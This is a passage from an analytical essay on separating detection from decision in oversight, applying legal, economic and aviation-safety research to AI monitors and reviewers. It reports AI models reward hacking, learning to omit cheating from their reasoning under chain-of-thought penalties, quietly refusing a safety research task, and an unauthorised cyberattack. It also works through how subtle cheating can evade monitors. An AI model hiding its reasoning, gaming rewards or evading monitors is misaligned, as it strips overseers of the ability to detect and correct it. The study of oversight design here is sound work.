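The European Commission goes further in combining the roles. In competition cases, it investigates companies, brings the charges and decides whether to fine them. Wils (2004), in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function*, weighs the advantages of this arrangement against its disadvantages. A combined agency can use its expertise throughout a case and doesn't have to explain the case to a new party. But officials who build a case may come to believe in it, and they may want to justify years of work or show that the agency is active. Giving the decision to another official in the same agency deals mainly with the first problem, because that official still works for an agency with an interest in getting results.

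In *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, Wils concludes that European human rights law gives no reason to abandon the combined system. He relies partly on *Menarini* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine from Italy's competition authority because independent courts could fully review it. The law therefore allows some bias in the first decision if an independent party can correct it later. This works for a fine that a company can get back or a banned account that a platform can restore, but it doesn't help when an overseer wrongly allows an agent to delete a database.

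### Why win rates mislead

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of bias concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. For years, its enforcement staff could bring many cases either in federal court or before administrative law judges, who work for the SEC but not for the enforcement staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC won 90% of cases before its own judges and 69% in court. Defendants, members of Congress and federal judges cited the figures as evidence that the SEC's in-house forum favored the agency.

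Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, collected cases against 8,021 defendants that the SEC filed from 2007 to 2015. She could reproduce the newspaper's figures only by leaving out summary judgments, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. The SEC won 96% of those in court. The gap between the two forums depends heavily on which outcomes count:

| Cases counted | SEC wins in federal court | SEC wins before its own judges |
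|---|---|---|
| Trials and in-house hearings only | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| All cases decided by a judge or jury | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus cases the SEC apparently dropped as unwinnable | 80.2% | 89.0% |

Only the last gap is statistically significant, and it depends on cases that the SEC abandoned before a ruling. The mix of cases also differs. The SEC lost more than 40% of the insider trading cases that defendants fought to a decision, and it filed nearly all of those in court. After controlling for the type of violation, any related criminal case and whether the defendant was a person or a firm, Velikonja found no significant link between the forum and the judge's ruling.

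Equal win rates would not prove that the judges were fair, either, because the SEC chose where to file. Suppose neutral judges would side with the SEC in 95% of strong cases and 60% of weak ones. If the SEC sent the strong cases to court and the weak ones to its own judges, fair treatment would produce win rates of 95% in court and 60% before its own judges. Equal rates would then be evidence of serious bias. If the SEC did the reverse, equal rates would suggest that its own judges were unusually tough on it.

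About three-quarters of the defendants settled, and only 3.6% went to trial or a full in-house hearing. A defendant who expects a biased hearing has more reason to settle, so the worst bias might never appear in the win rate. Velikonja concludes that win rates are not a useful measure of fairness here.

Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem. Zaring, in *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, read five years of the judges' opinions and concluded that they were unbiased. *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage* proposes using text analysis to identify the kinds of cases that a 2010 law allowed the SEC to move in-house, and comparing how outcomes changed for those cases and for others. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave defendants facing fines for securities fraud the right to a jury, which removed most of the SEC's choice in such cases. An AI company would have the same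 problem if it compared how often a monitor and a human reviewer uphold flags. If the monitor keeps the obvious cases and escalates the doubtful ones, the two rates are weak evidence of which one judges better.

### Deciders who defer

A separate decider with no stake in a flag can still fail to judge it independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, leads people to act on false alarms and overlook problems the machine did not flag. Deciders can also approve requests out of habit, as Anthropic's testers increasingly did over a long coding session.

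Deference can affect decisions by human colleagues too. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018), in *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, gave 60 Swedish police officers 12 scenarios. The officers decided whether to apprehend the suspect in four scenarios and were told a colleague's or a prosecutor's decision in the other eight. They then prepared questions for the suspect. Overall, their questions presumed more guilt when the suspect had been apprehended. Of the two remedies tested, letting officers choose questions from a ready-made list showed more promise than having a different officer make the decision. Lidén and colleagues suggest that officers may be reluctant to doubt a colleague, especially a senior one, or may feel less responsible when someone else has made the decision. Changing the decision-maker seemed to help more among the Swedish judges, which suggests that the benefit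 of a second party depends on the working culture.

AI deciders can be even more deferential. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer, the model was in much the same position as a new decider who reads a case and learns that someone else reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma was also told how accurate the other party was. Even when that party was 50% accurate, no better than chance, Gemma switched about half the time on questions where it had been 77% confident. When the other party was 70% accurate, Gemma switched about half the time on questions where it had been 96% confident, although by Bayes' rule it should still have been 91% confident in its original answer.

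A small amount of deference can undo the benefit of human review. In the chatbot example, reviewers confirm only 2% of the false flags, and a confirmed flag has a 46% chance of being real. If they also confirm one flag in ten without reading it, they confirm flags on about 590 harmless conversations instead of 100, and the chance that a confirmed flag is real falls to 13%, below the 20% threshold for a ban. Confirming only about 5% of flags unread is enough to bring the chance down to that threshold, because false flags far outnumber real ones.

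### What an approval rate can show

Managers often judge reviewers by their approval rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests from coding agents are dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 100 requests. Her approval rate is 99% whether she refused all the dangerous requests or picked 100 at random, in which case she probably caught about one dangerous request and let about 99 through.

A reviewer's approval rate is informative only alongside an estimate of how many requests she should have refused. If she approved 9,900 of 10,000 requests and 500 were dangerous, she let through at least 400 dangerous ones. Similarly, the approval rate of an automated reviewer, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, can't show by itself whether the reviewer is careful or lax. How often a reviewer agrees with a detector's flags is also ambiguous, because 99% agreement could come from an excellent detector or from a reviewer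 who agrees almost automatically.

### Planting known errors

To measure whether reviewers actually examine cases, a company can plant some whose correct answers it already knows. Airports do this by superimposing images of weapons on X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic ran a similar test when it inserted the dangerous command into its testers' sessions, and it found a weakness that the approval rate among ordinary users could not have shown.

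Planted cases also help estimate how many real dangerous requests the reviewer approved. Suppose the company adds 50 dangerous requests to her queue, rigged so that approving them does no harm, and she refuses 20, a catch rate of 40%. If an investigation then finds that 80 of her 100 refusals of real requests were justified, the queue probably contained about 80/0.4 = 200 real dangerous requests, of which she approved 120. With only 50 planted cases, this estimate is rough. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, in which case she approved between about 70 and 210.

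The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers look better than they are when the planted errors are obvious, or so frequent that people expect them and search harder. With AI reviewers, the result also depends on who wrote the planted errors. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 told good patches from bad ones almost perfectly when another model had written them, even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own. Its accuracy fell on patches it had written itself. A company that tests a self-monitoring agent only with errors written by another model would therefore overestimate how well the agent catches its own.

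To measure deference, the company should plant false flags as well as dangerous requests. If it adds 200 harmless conversations to the chatbot reviewers' queue and marks them as flagged, careful reviewers would mistakenly confirm about four. Reviewers who also confirm one flag in twenty without checking it would confirm about 14. The company could also hide the detector's verdict from a random half of the reviewers. If, on cases the detector gets wrong, the reviewers who see its verdict reach the same verdict much more often than those who don't, they are deferring to it.

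Such a test also suggests a partial remedy, which is to show the decider the detector's evidence but withhold its conclusion until she has recorded her own. She can use the conclusion afterwards, and the company can track how often it changes her mind. This takes more time than approving a recommendation, so it makes most sense for bans and other responses that do serious harm when they are wrong.

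### Weighing bias against lost knowledge

A handover can add knowledge as well as lose it. The database owner in the earlier example knows more than the monitor about who uses the database, so escalating to her improves the decision even if the monitor is unbiased. The difficult cases are those where the detector has followed events for hours and the decider sees only a summary.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged users are dangerous. A detector that rules on its own flags bans 190 of them, along with 160 harmless users. A separate decider with less commitment to the flags and less context bans 160 dangerous users and 40 harmless ones. If a wrongful ban counts as one unit of harm and a missed danger as four, both arrangements do 200 units of harm. If a missed danger also counts as one unit, the separate decider does less harm (80 units versus 170). If it counts as ten, the detector does less harm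 (260 units versus 440).

A detector that has committed to a flag leans towards enforcement, so having another party decide mainly prevents wrongful responses. Criminal courts have a strong reason to separate the roles because they consider convicting an innocent person the worse error. The argument is weaker for a monitor guarding a production database, where a wrongful block makes the agent retry and a miss may destroy the data. A company can replace these invented figures with its own by testing combined and separate roles on the same planted cases and counting the errors.

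## How consequences change what gets reported

The figures for the 1,000 flagged users assumed that the detector receives the same evidence no matter who decides what to do about a flag. That assumption is doubtful when the people or systems being monitored can influence that evidence. If a flag leads straight to punishment, they have a reason to hide the evidence. US aviation officials faced this problem in the 1970s, and AI developers now face a version of it in training.

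### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme that offered pilots and air traffic controllers limited immunity for reporting such incidents. Many of them distrusted the programme because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has the expertise to understand the reports but no power to punish a pilot. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before a report enters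 the database, and the FAA has agreed not to ask for them.

The FAA had offered immunity when it ran the programme itself, but the offer alone was not enough to get people to report. A regulator that holds a confession can change its policy or use the confession as a lead, but not against someone whose name it never receives.

FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to NASA in an enforcement case, but the agency can still learn about a violation from radar or an inspector and put it on the pilot's record. It then waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that don't reveal a lack of competence, and only pilots whom the FAA hasn't found in violation within the past five years. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities without removing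 the names.

Suppose that a pilot strays from her assigned altitude, that the usual penalty is a 60-day suspension, and that the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out. If she confesses to the FAA without immunity, she loses 60 days. If she stays silent, she loses six days on average. If she reports to NASA, the suspension is waived and she loses none. The waiver is valuable only because the FAA might catch her some other way, so the system depends on the FAA continuing to detect and punish violations itself. The waiver's exclusions also matter, because without them a pilot could break a rule deliberately and then avoid the suspension by filing a report.

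NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and uses them to warn the FAA and airlines about hazards such as confusing charts. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also introduced ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance equipment and better crew training over the same period. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common an incident is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have more reason to report mistakes that someone else may have noticed.

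Denmark offers better evidence that protection increases reporting. After a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of that increase came from minor events that nobody had previously expected controllers to report.

### When a model's reasoning affects its reward

Many AI models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning sometimes includes a stated plan to cheat, which gives developers an admission similar to a pilot's confession. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader deducts points when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can improve its score either by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

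Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed both effects in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat on some of them by making the program quit before the tests ran. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of such cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. The researchers then penalised the model during training when the monitor flagged cheating. Some of the cheating stopped, but much continued, and the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect most of the remaining cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers leave the chain of thought out of the reward, even if they give up some immediate improvement in behaviour.

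Google found a similar pattern when it analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

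Telltale words fell by 61%, but the number of hacks that the model admitted may have fallen much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The words may have fallen further because the model used fewer of them per hack, or because it talked less about hacks that it did not carry out. A manager who tracked only the words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

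Showing the grader the reasoning may not have caused the rise in hacking, because models often find more ways to exploit a grader as training goes on. There is stronger evidence that showing the reasoning made the model talk less about hacking, since such talk stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's access. But the runs were small, and the effect may vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, which could make it easier for them to leave out incriminating passages.

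### Leaks at Anthropic

A company can decide to keep reasoning out of the reward and still fail to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, of how often reasoning leaked into the reward calculation by mistake:

| Model | Share of training episodes with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
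| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

An episode is one attempt at a task. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. Webull reports that Anthropic regards the 2.7% as a lower bound and wants new controls to bring the figure below 0.1%.

A leak lets the grader reward or punish the reasoning, but the grader may not do so. The percentages therefore measure exposure, and a small exposure could matter more if it came late in training. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to a monitor trying to catch misbehaviour, as measured by SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents attempt hidden sabotage. Anthropic did not find that the reasoning had become less faithful to the model's actual thinking.

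Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which discusses an earlier estimate of about 8% for Mythos Preview, argues that the accidental leaks are probably not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. It suggests instead that training that rewards polished answers may also polish Claude's private reasoning, because Claude does not separate the two sharply. Redwood Research also expects such training mostly to discourage models from writing down thoughts they can manage without, so a model would have more trouble hiding its plan on a task hard enough to require written reasoning.

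Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic built training tasks independently and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for leaks. It suggests having someone read 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8% contained leaks, this check would almost certainly have found one. It would be less reliable for rarer leaks, with a 94% chance of finding at least one at a leak rate of 2.7%, 24% at 0.27% and 10% at 0.1%, which is Anthropic's new target. To have a 95% chance at that target rate, the reader would need about 3,000 examples.

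Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that alters the reasoning, leaves the rest of the attempt unchanged, and checks whether the reward changes. This is a good way to audit the separation because it measures whether reasoning influences the grade, whatever the company's policy is. It could also run on far more examples than a person could read. Such audits are needed for more than reasoning, since the same Anthropic report disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without biological-risk classifiers for almost a year.

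### Rewarding confessions

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehaviour, but they must encourage confession without encouraging the offence, the same problem that the FAA's exclusions address. Anthropic built a training dataset in which a model misbehaves and then reports what it did. It meant to train the model only on the report, but a bug gave the misbehaviour equal weight, so the model learned both. When developers wrote a harmful opening for the model to continue, the model at that stage of training was about twice as likely to continue in a harmful direction as Mythos Preview was at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted the training from before the mistake.

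In another case from the same report, a model refused a task without saying so. As part of a safety experiment, Anthropic had asked Claude agents to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. The agents improved existing methods but did not invent new ones, and the researchers noticed only three days later, when they read the agents' notebook. thezvi argues that a model needs the freedom to refuse and to say so openly. A developer who penalises every open refusal gives future models a reason to refuse quietly, though nothing in this case shows that fear of a penalty caused the silence.

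### Penalising actions instead

The experiments by OpenAI and Google tested penalties on reasoning, and do not show that penalties on actions backfire in the same way. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a model can drop a sentence from its reasoning and still cheat as before. To escape a penalty on the cheating itself, it has to stop cheating or find a method that the monitor is less likely to catch, which may be difficult.

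Penalties on actions create a similar problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and lose some of that reward when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If violations still increase the average reward, training can teach an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Baum offers this as an explanation for the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand.

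Suppose cheating raises a model's reward by 1 and getting caught lowers it by 5. If the monitor catches an obvious method of cheating 60% of the time, that method lowers the reward by 2 on average. A subtle method that it catches 5% of the time raises the reward by 0.75. Training would discourage the obvious method and reinforce the subtle one. If the model switches to the subtle method and still cheats 1,000 times, the monitor's correct flags fall from 600 to 50, and the developer may think the problem has nearly gone away.

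A larger penalty helps only if the monitor can tell the subtle method from honest work. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *P* the penalty, *d* the chance that the monitor flags a cheat and *f* the chance that it flags an honest attempt. An honest model also loses *fP* on average to false alarms, so cheating pays when

*g* > (*d* − *f*)*P*.

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 33 to deter the subtle method. If the model finds a method that the monitor flags only 2% of the time, no penalty can deter it, because the monitor flags honest work just as often. Baum therefore warns that more training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. In Baum's view, better monitors help but still leave developers in a contest where even one loss may be too many.

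Baum also argues that rewards can encourage motivated reasoning, in which a model persuades itself that an action is acceptable because it earns reward, even if the grader never reads the reasoning. Google's comparison run is somewhat reassuring about openness, since the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate when the grader could not see those mentions. But a model can be open about what it is doing and still have persuaded itself that the action is acceptable.

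These arguments apply mainly to penalties that change the model. When the auto mode classifier blocks a deletion, the refusal does not by itself make future versions of Claude better at hiding deletions. It could if Anthropic later trained on records of blocked actions and rewarded the attempts that got through. Within a session, an agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another route, which may be safer or may just be one the classifier misses. A company can therefore let a monitor block actions and read reasoning while keeping the monitor's findings about the reasoning out of training.

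Training still has to discourage cheating. One option, similar to the division between the FAA and NASA, is to use one monitor of actions to set penalties and another, which can read the reasoning, only to measure how often the model cheats. If the first monitor's flags fall and the second's do not, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The second monitor stays useful only as long as its results do not shape the model, and Redwood Research points out that developers can accidentally put pressure on a supposedly separate measure in many ways. For example, a company that repeatedly adjusts its training until the second monitor raises few flags is also selecting for models that this monitor fails to catch.

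### Detectors who exaggerate

Models in training and pilots report on themselves, so they are more likely to be open if their reports aren't used to punish them. A detector who reports on someone else has different incentives, and may exaggerate to get the response he wants if he cannot choose it himself.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an informed party, here the detector, sends a message to a decider, who can't check it. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In a standard version of the model, the right response is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For an AI agent, 0 could mean leaving it alone and 1 could mean shutting it down permanently. The detector knows the right response but prefers one that is harsher by a fixed amount, his bias. The decider knows the bias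 and wants the right response, and her loss is the square of the distance between that response and the one she chooses.

Suppose the detector wants a response 0.1 harsher than the right one. If the decider believed every report, he would add 0.1 to the truth. She would then subtract 0.1 from his reports, which would lead him to add more. Exact reports therefore cannot remain credible, but rough ones can. The detector calls a case "minor" if the right response is below 0.3 and "serious" otherwise. The decider responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for minor cases and 0.65 for serious ones. When the right response is 0.3, the detector wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point he prefers the milder response, and above it he prefers the harsher one, so he has no reason to misreport.

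The two ranges have widths of 0.3 and 0.7. A range of width *w* contributes *w*³/12 to the average loss, so the decider loses

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

No set of messages gives her a smaller loss at this level of bias. If she lets the detector choose, he always overshoots by 0.1, and her loss is only 0.1² = 0.01. She therefore does better letting a mildly biased detector decide than deciding herself from his vague reports.

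With a bias of 0.3, the detector favors harsh responses so strongly that none of his messages are credible. The decider ignores him and chooses 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting him decide would raise the average loss slightly, to 0.3² = 0.09. She can improve on both by letting him decide up to a ceiling, an approach the economist Bengt Holmström studied. The best ceiling in this model is 1 minus the bias, or 0.7, because it prevents the most excessive responses while leaving him free to use his knowledge in milder cases.

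| Arrangement | Decider's average loss, bias 0.1 | Decider's average loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Decider uses the detector's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Decider has no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Detector decides up to the best ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a decider should delegate when the detector's bias is small compared with her own uncertainty. In the example, delegation beats communication whenever the bias is small enough for the detector to send any credible message. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decider worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A detector who expects a veto may propose whatever the decider will accept instead of what the evidence supports.

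The case for separation is stronger in many real situations than in the model. The decider in the model has no knowledge of her own, whereas the database owner knows things that the monitor does not. The decider also can't check the detector's claims, but an AI monitor can attach the command, the files affected and the agent's recent history to its flag, so that anyone can see whether the danger is real. This makes exaggeration harder, though the monitor could still omit evidence in the agent's favour. The proper scoring rules discussed earlier can also discourage exaggeration if somebody later learns the truth.

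### Detectors who stop looking

A detector without authority may also put less effort into finding problems. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, when the superior has the right to decide, the subordinate's research affects the outcome only if the superior is uninformed. If she often overrules him, he has less reason to do the research.

Suppose the superior learns what the projects are worth 60% of the time, and the subordinate gains 1 when his favourite project goes ahead and 0.5 when hers does. His own research succeeds with probability *e* and takes effort equivalent to losing *e*²/2. If she decides, his research helps him only in the 40% of cases where she knows nothing, so he chooses *e* = 0.4. If he decides, successful research replaces an outcome worth 0.3 to him on average (0.6 × 0.5) with one worth 1, so he chooses *e* = 0.7.

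Whether she should give up control to get that extra effort depends on how closely their interests match. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her. If his favourite is worth 0.9 to her, delegation raises her expected gain from 0.74 to 0.81. If it is worth only 0.5, delegation lowers the gain from 0.68 to 0.53. These figures are for a fixed amount of research on her part, but she might do less after delegating.

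The theory applies readily to people who look for problems in AI systems. An analyst who spends weeks tracing an agent's suspicious behaviour, and then sees managers dismiss the finding, will probably investigate the next case less thoroughly. A deployed classifier performs the same computation whether or not anyone acts on its flags, but the people who maintain it may lose interest or their budget if nobody uses the results.

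An AI monitor can still change what it reports if developers train it on the decider's rulings. Suppose they give it one point for each flag reviewers uphold and deduct one for each they reject. Even if the reviewers are always right, the monitor does best by flagging only cases that are more than 50% likely to be real. The chatbot company wants to review any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so this training would suppress most of the flags the company needs. To restore the 1% threshold, the developers would have to award 99 points for each upheld flag and deduct one for each rejected flag.

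## Collusion between the watcher and the watched

A detector may also stay silent because the party it watches has given it an incentive to. Dividing the work between a detector and a decider is a traditional defence against bribery, but a wrongdoer needs only one of them to cooperate, because the detector can withhold a flag and the decider can dismiss one.

### What silence is worth

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem with three parties. A principal hires a supervisor to find out something about an agent. The supervisor doesn't always find proof. She can't forge it, but when she finds it, she can hide it and report that she found nothing. The agent gains from her silence, so he may bribe her. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) works through a version in which the agent is a regulated firm that may have low costs. If the regulator proves that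 the firm's costs are low, the government pays it less. If the regulator doesn't, a low-cost firm keeps the difference as profit, and that profit is the most it can offer as a bribe.

Suppose a company hires an outside reviewer to check a contractor's AI agents, and proof of sabotage would cost the contractor $100,000. He would pay up to that amount to hide it. If the reviewer earns a flat fee, she gains nothing by reporting, so a small bribe may be enough. The company can counter this by offering her a reward for proof. Suppose each dollar of a bribe is worth only 60 cents to her because she has to conceal it. The contractor's largest bribe is then worth $60,000 to her, so the reward has to be at least that much. If the reward were only $40,000, he could offer her $80,000, which is worth $48,000 to her, and both would gain by hiding the proof.

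Harsher penalties therefore make it more expensive to prevent silence. If proof cost the contractor $200,000, the reward would have to double. In Laffont's model, the government responds by reducing the profit the firm could protect with a bribe, even though this means accepting less output from high-cost firms.

The contractor could also pay the reviewer to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this kind of deal from an agreement to misreport what she found, and show that the principal can ignore deals to stop looking if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. A reviewer who expects to find proof easily would give up a likely reward by agreeing not to look. Planted errors are better at exposing a reviewer who has stopped looking than one who misreports, because a reviewer who isn't looking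 misses the planted errors too. A reviewer who hides only a particular contractor's sabotage may still report every planted error in other people's work.

### Two reviewers who don't compare notes

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting monitoring among several regulators can make them harder to corrupt. In their model, the regulators divide up the information, and each can report directly to the government. This differs from having one party flag a problem and another decide what to do about it, because a single honest regulator is enough to get the evidence to the government.

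Suppose the company uses two tests for sabotage, one of the agent's logs and one of its code. Each finds proof in 70% of real cases, and the results are independent. A single reviewer who runs both tests finds proof 91% of the time, and the company has to pay her $60,000 each time, an average of $54,600 per case of sabotage. Now suppose that separate reviewers run the two tests and neither knows what the other has found. When the first finds proof, there is a 70% chance that the second has found it too and will report it, in which case the first reviewer's silence is worthless. Her silence is worth $60,000 only in the other 30% of cases, or $18,000 on average, so a reward of $18,000 is enough. Since each reviewer finds proof 70% of the time, the company pays the two of them an average total of $25,200 per case, less than half what it would pay the single reviewer.

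A reward of $18,000 for every report can still fail, because if each reviewer expects the other to take a bribe, silence becomes worth more than $18,000 and both may accept. Laffont proposes paying the full $60,000 to a reviewer who reports alone and nothing when both report. The average cost is the same, but a reviewer who expects her colleague to stay silent now earns at least as much by reporting as by staying silent herself.

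The saving depends on neither reviewer knowing what the other has found before deciding whether to take a bribe. If they do know, Laffont calculates that the company pays as much as it would pay one reviewer. He thinks the main weakness of arguments of this kind is the assumption that regulators don't collude with each other. Two reviewers in the same position can easily trade favours. The principal also has to adjust the rewards, because otherwise the second reviewer is just another person who can ask for a bribe.

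Overlap between the reviewers' findings helps prevent bribery but limits how much a second reviewer adds to detection. In Laffont's model, for a given overall chance of finding proof, separation saves more when the two regulators tend to find the same things. If they always found the same proof, neither one's silence would be worth a bribe, because the other would have the proof too. But the second reviewer would then catch nothing that the first missed.

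Oversight can also be split between people who check at different times. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare one agency that inspects a firm before an accident and investigates it afterwards with two agencies that divide these jobs. A corrupt inspector who also runs the later investigation can spread her bribes over both stages and protect the deal. A separate investigator may uncover both the firm's carelessness and the bribe. Canada separated these jobs in aviation. Its Department of Transport set safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes until the government created an independent board for the investigations. An AI company could similarly have one team watch agents live and another audit the logs months later, with the logs stored where the first team can't edit them.

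Laffont notes that separation means paying a second regulator and that specialised regulators may be easier to corrupt. The case for separation is stronger when more is at stake. *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (Hemsley, 2016) finds it optimal when the regulated projects are large.

### Threatening the innocent

In Tirole's model, the supervisor can't forge proof, so an innocent agent has nothing to fear. But many flags in AI oversight contain no proof, only a score or a reviewer's opinion that a user seems dangerous. A detector who can ban users on that basis can demand money from someone who has done nothing wrong. *Does it matter who extorts?* points out that bribery benefits both parties, while extortion benefits only the officer. The victim therefore has a reason to complain, if someone other than the extorter will hear the complaint.

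*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows how extortion also weakens deterrence. In its main example, the fine is $10,000 and officers catch 11% of offenders, so an offence costs $1,100 on average. Corrupt officers take a $7,000 bribe instead, which lowers the average cost to $770. They also threaten to frame innocent people, who have a 3.3% chance of paying $7,000, or $231 on average. Breaking the law then costs only $539 more than obeying it, about half the original $1,100.

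Rewards for reporting offenders reduce bribery but encourage officers to frame people. Suppose the state detects a tenth of all bribes and a tenth of all framings, and fines everyone involved $10,000 except the people framed. By Polinsky and Shavell's formulas, stopping bribery takes a reward of $8,000, but any reward above about $1,100 makes framing profitable. The state would have to detect 44% of framings to offer $8,000 safely. A company that pays its reviewers well for each confirmed flag needs equally serious checks for false flags.

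Punishing extortion can backfire in Polinsky and Shavell's model. An officer who can no longer safely take money for leaving an innocent person alone may instead report that person and collect the reward, which is worse for the victim. They conclude that the state should focus on penalising bribery and framing, although they accept that different assumptions could justify penalising extortion as well.

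Separating detection from enforcement addresses the threat more directly. A detector who needs someone else's approval for a ban can't credibly threaten an innocent user unless the approver confirms flags without reading the evidence. Requiring evidence from a source the detector can't alter, such as the provider's own access logs, also brings the situation closer to Tirole's model.

### What a second approval does

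Suppose each overseer has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. A corrupt overseer suppresses true flags and pushes false ones, while an honest overseer always gets the case right. If one overseer both flags and decides, wrongful enforcement and suppression each have a probability of 10%. If a second overseer must also approve, wrongful enforcement requires both to be corrupt, so its probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a true flag leads to enforcement only if both are honest, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the probability of suppression rises to 19%.

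Whether this is an improvement depends on the cases. Of the 1,000 flagged users in the earlier example, 200 are dangerous. The second approval prevents 72 wrongful bans but lets 18 more dangerous users escape. These effects cancel out if a missed danger is four times as bad as a wrongful ban, and the approval does net harm if a missed danger is worse than that. Laffont, drawing on Sah and Stiglitz's work on fallible decision-makers, finds the same break-even point between requiring both parties to approve and letting either act alone.

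Adding a second detector that reports to the same decider cuts suppression from 19% to 10.9%, because a corrupt detector can no longer suppress a case alone. Adding more detectors can't bring it below 10%, because a corrupt decider can dismiss every flag. To get below that, a second detector has to report to a different decider, which in a company often means the board. With two separate detector-decider pairs, either of which can act alone, suppression falls to 3.6% and wrongful enforcement is only 2%.

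All these figures assume that the overseers fail independently. The last two columns of the table instead assume a 50% chance that a common cause makes them all corrupt or all honest. Each overseer still has a 10% chance of being corrupt.

| Arrangement | Wrongful enforcement, independent | Suppression, independent | Wrongful enforcement, common cause | Suppression, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
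| One overseer flags and decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Detector and approver must agree | 1% | 19% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either of two overseers may act | 19% | 1% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Two detectors, one decider | 1.9% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Majority of three overseers | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Two separate detector-decider pairs | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 6.8% |

If the cause were completely shared, every row would show 10% and 10%, and the company would be paying up to four overseers for the protection of one. Even if the common cause operates only one time in ten, the probability of wrongful enforcement with a second approval nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.9%.

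The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. The reasoning step in Anthropic's auto mode works as a second approval, and it dismissed about one in nine of the real oversteps that the fast filter had caught.

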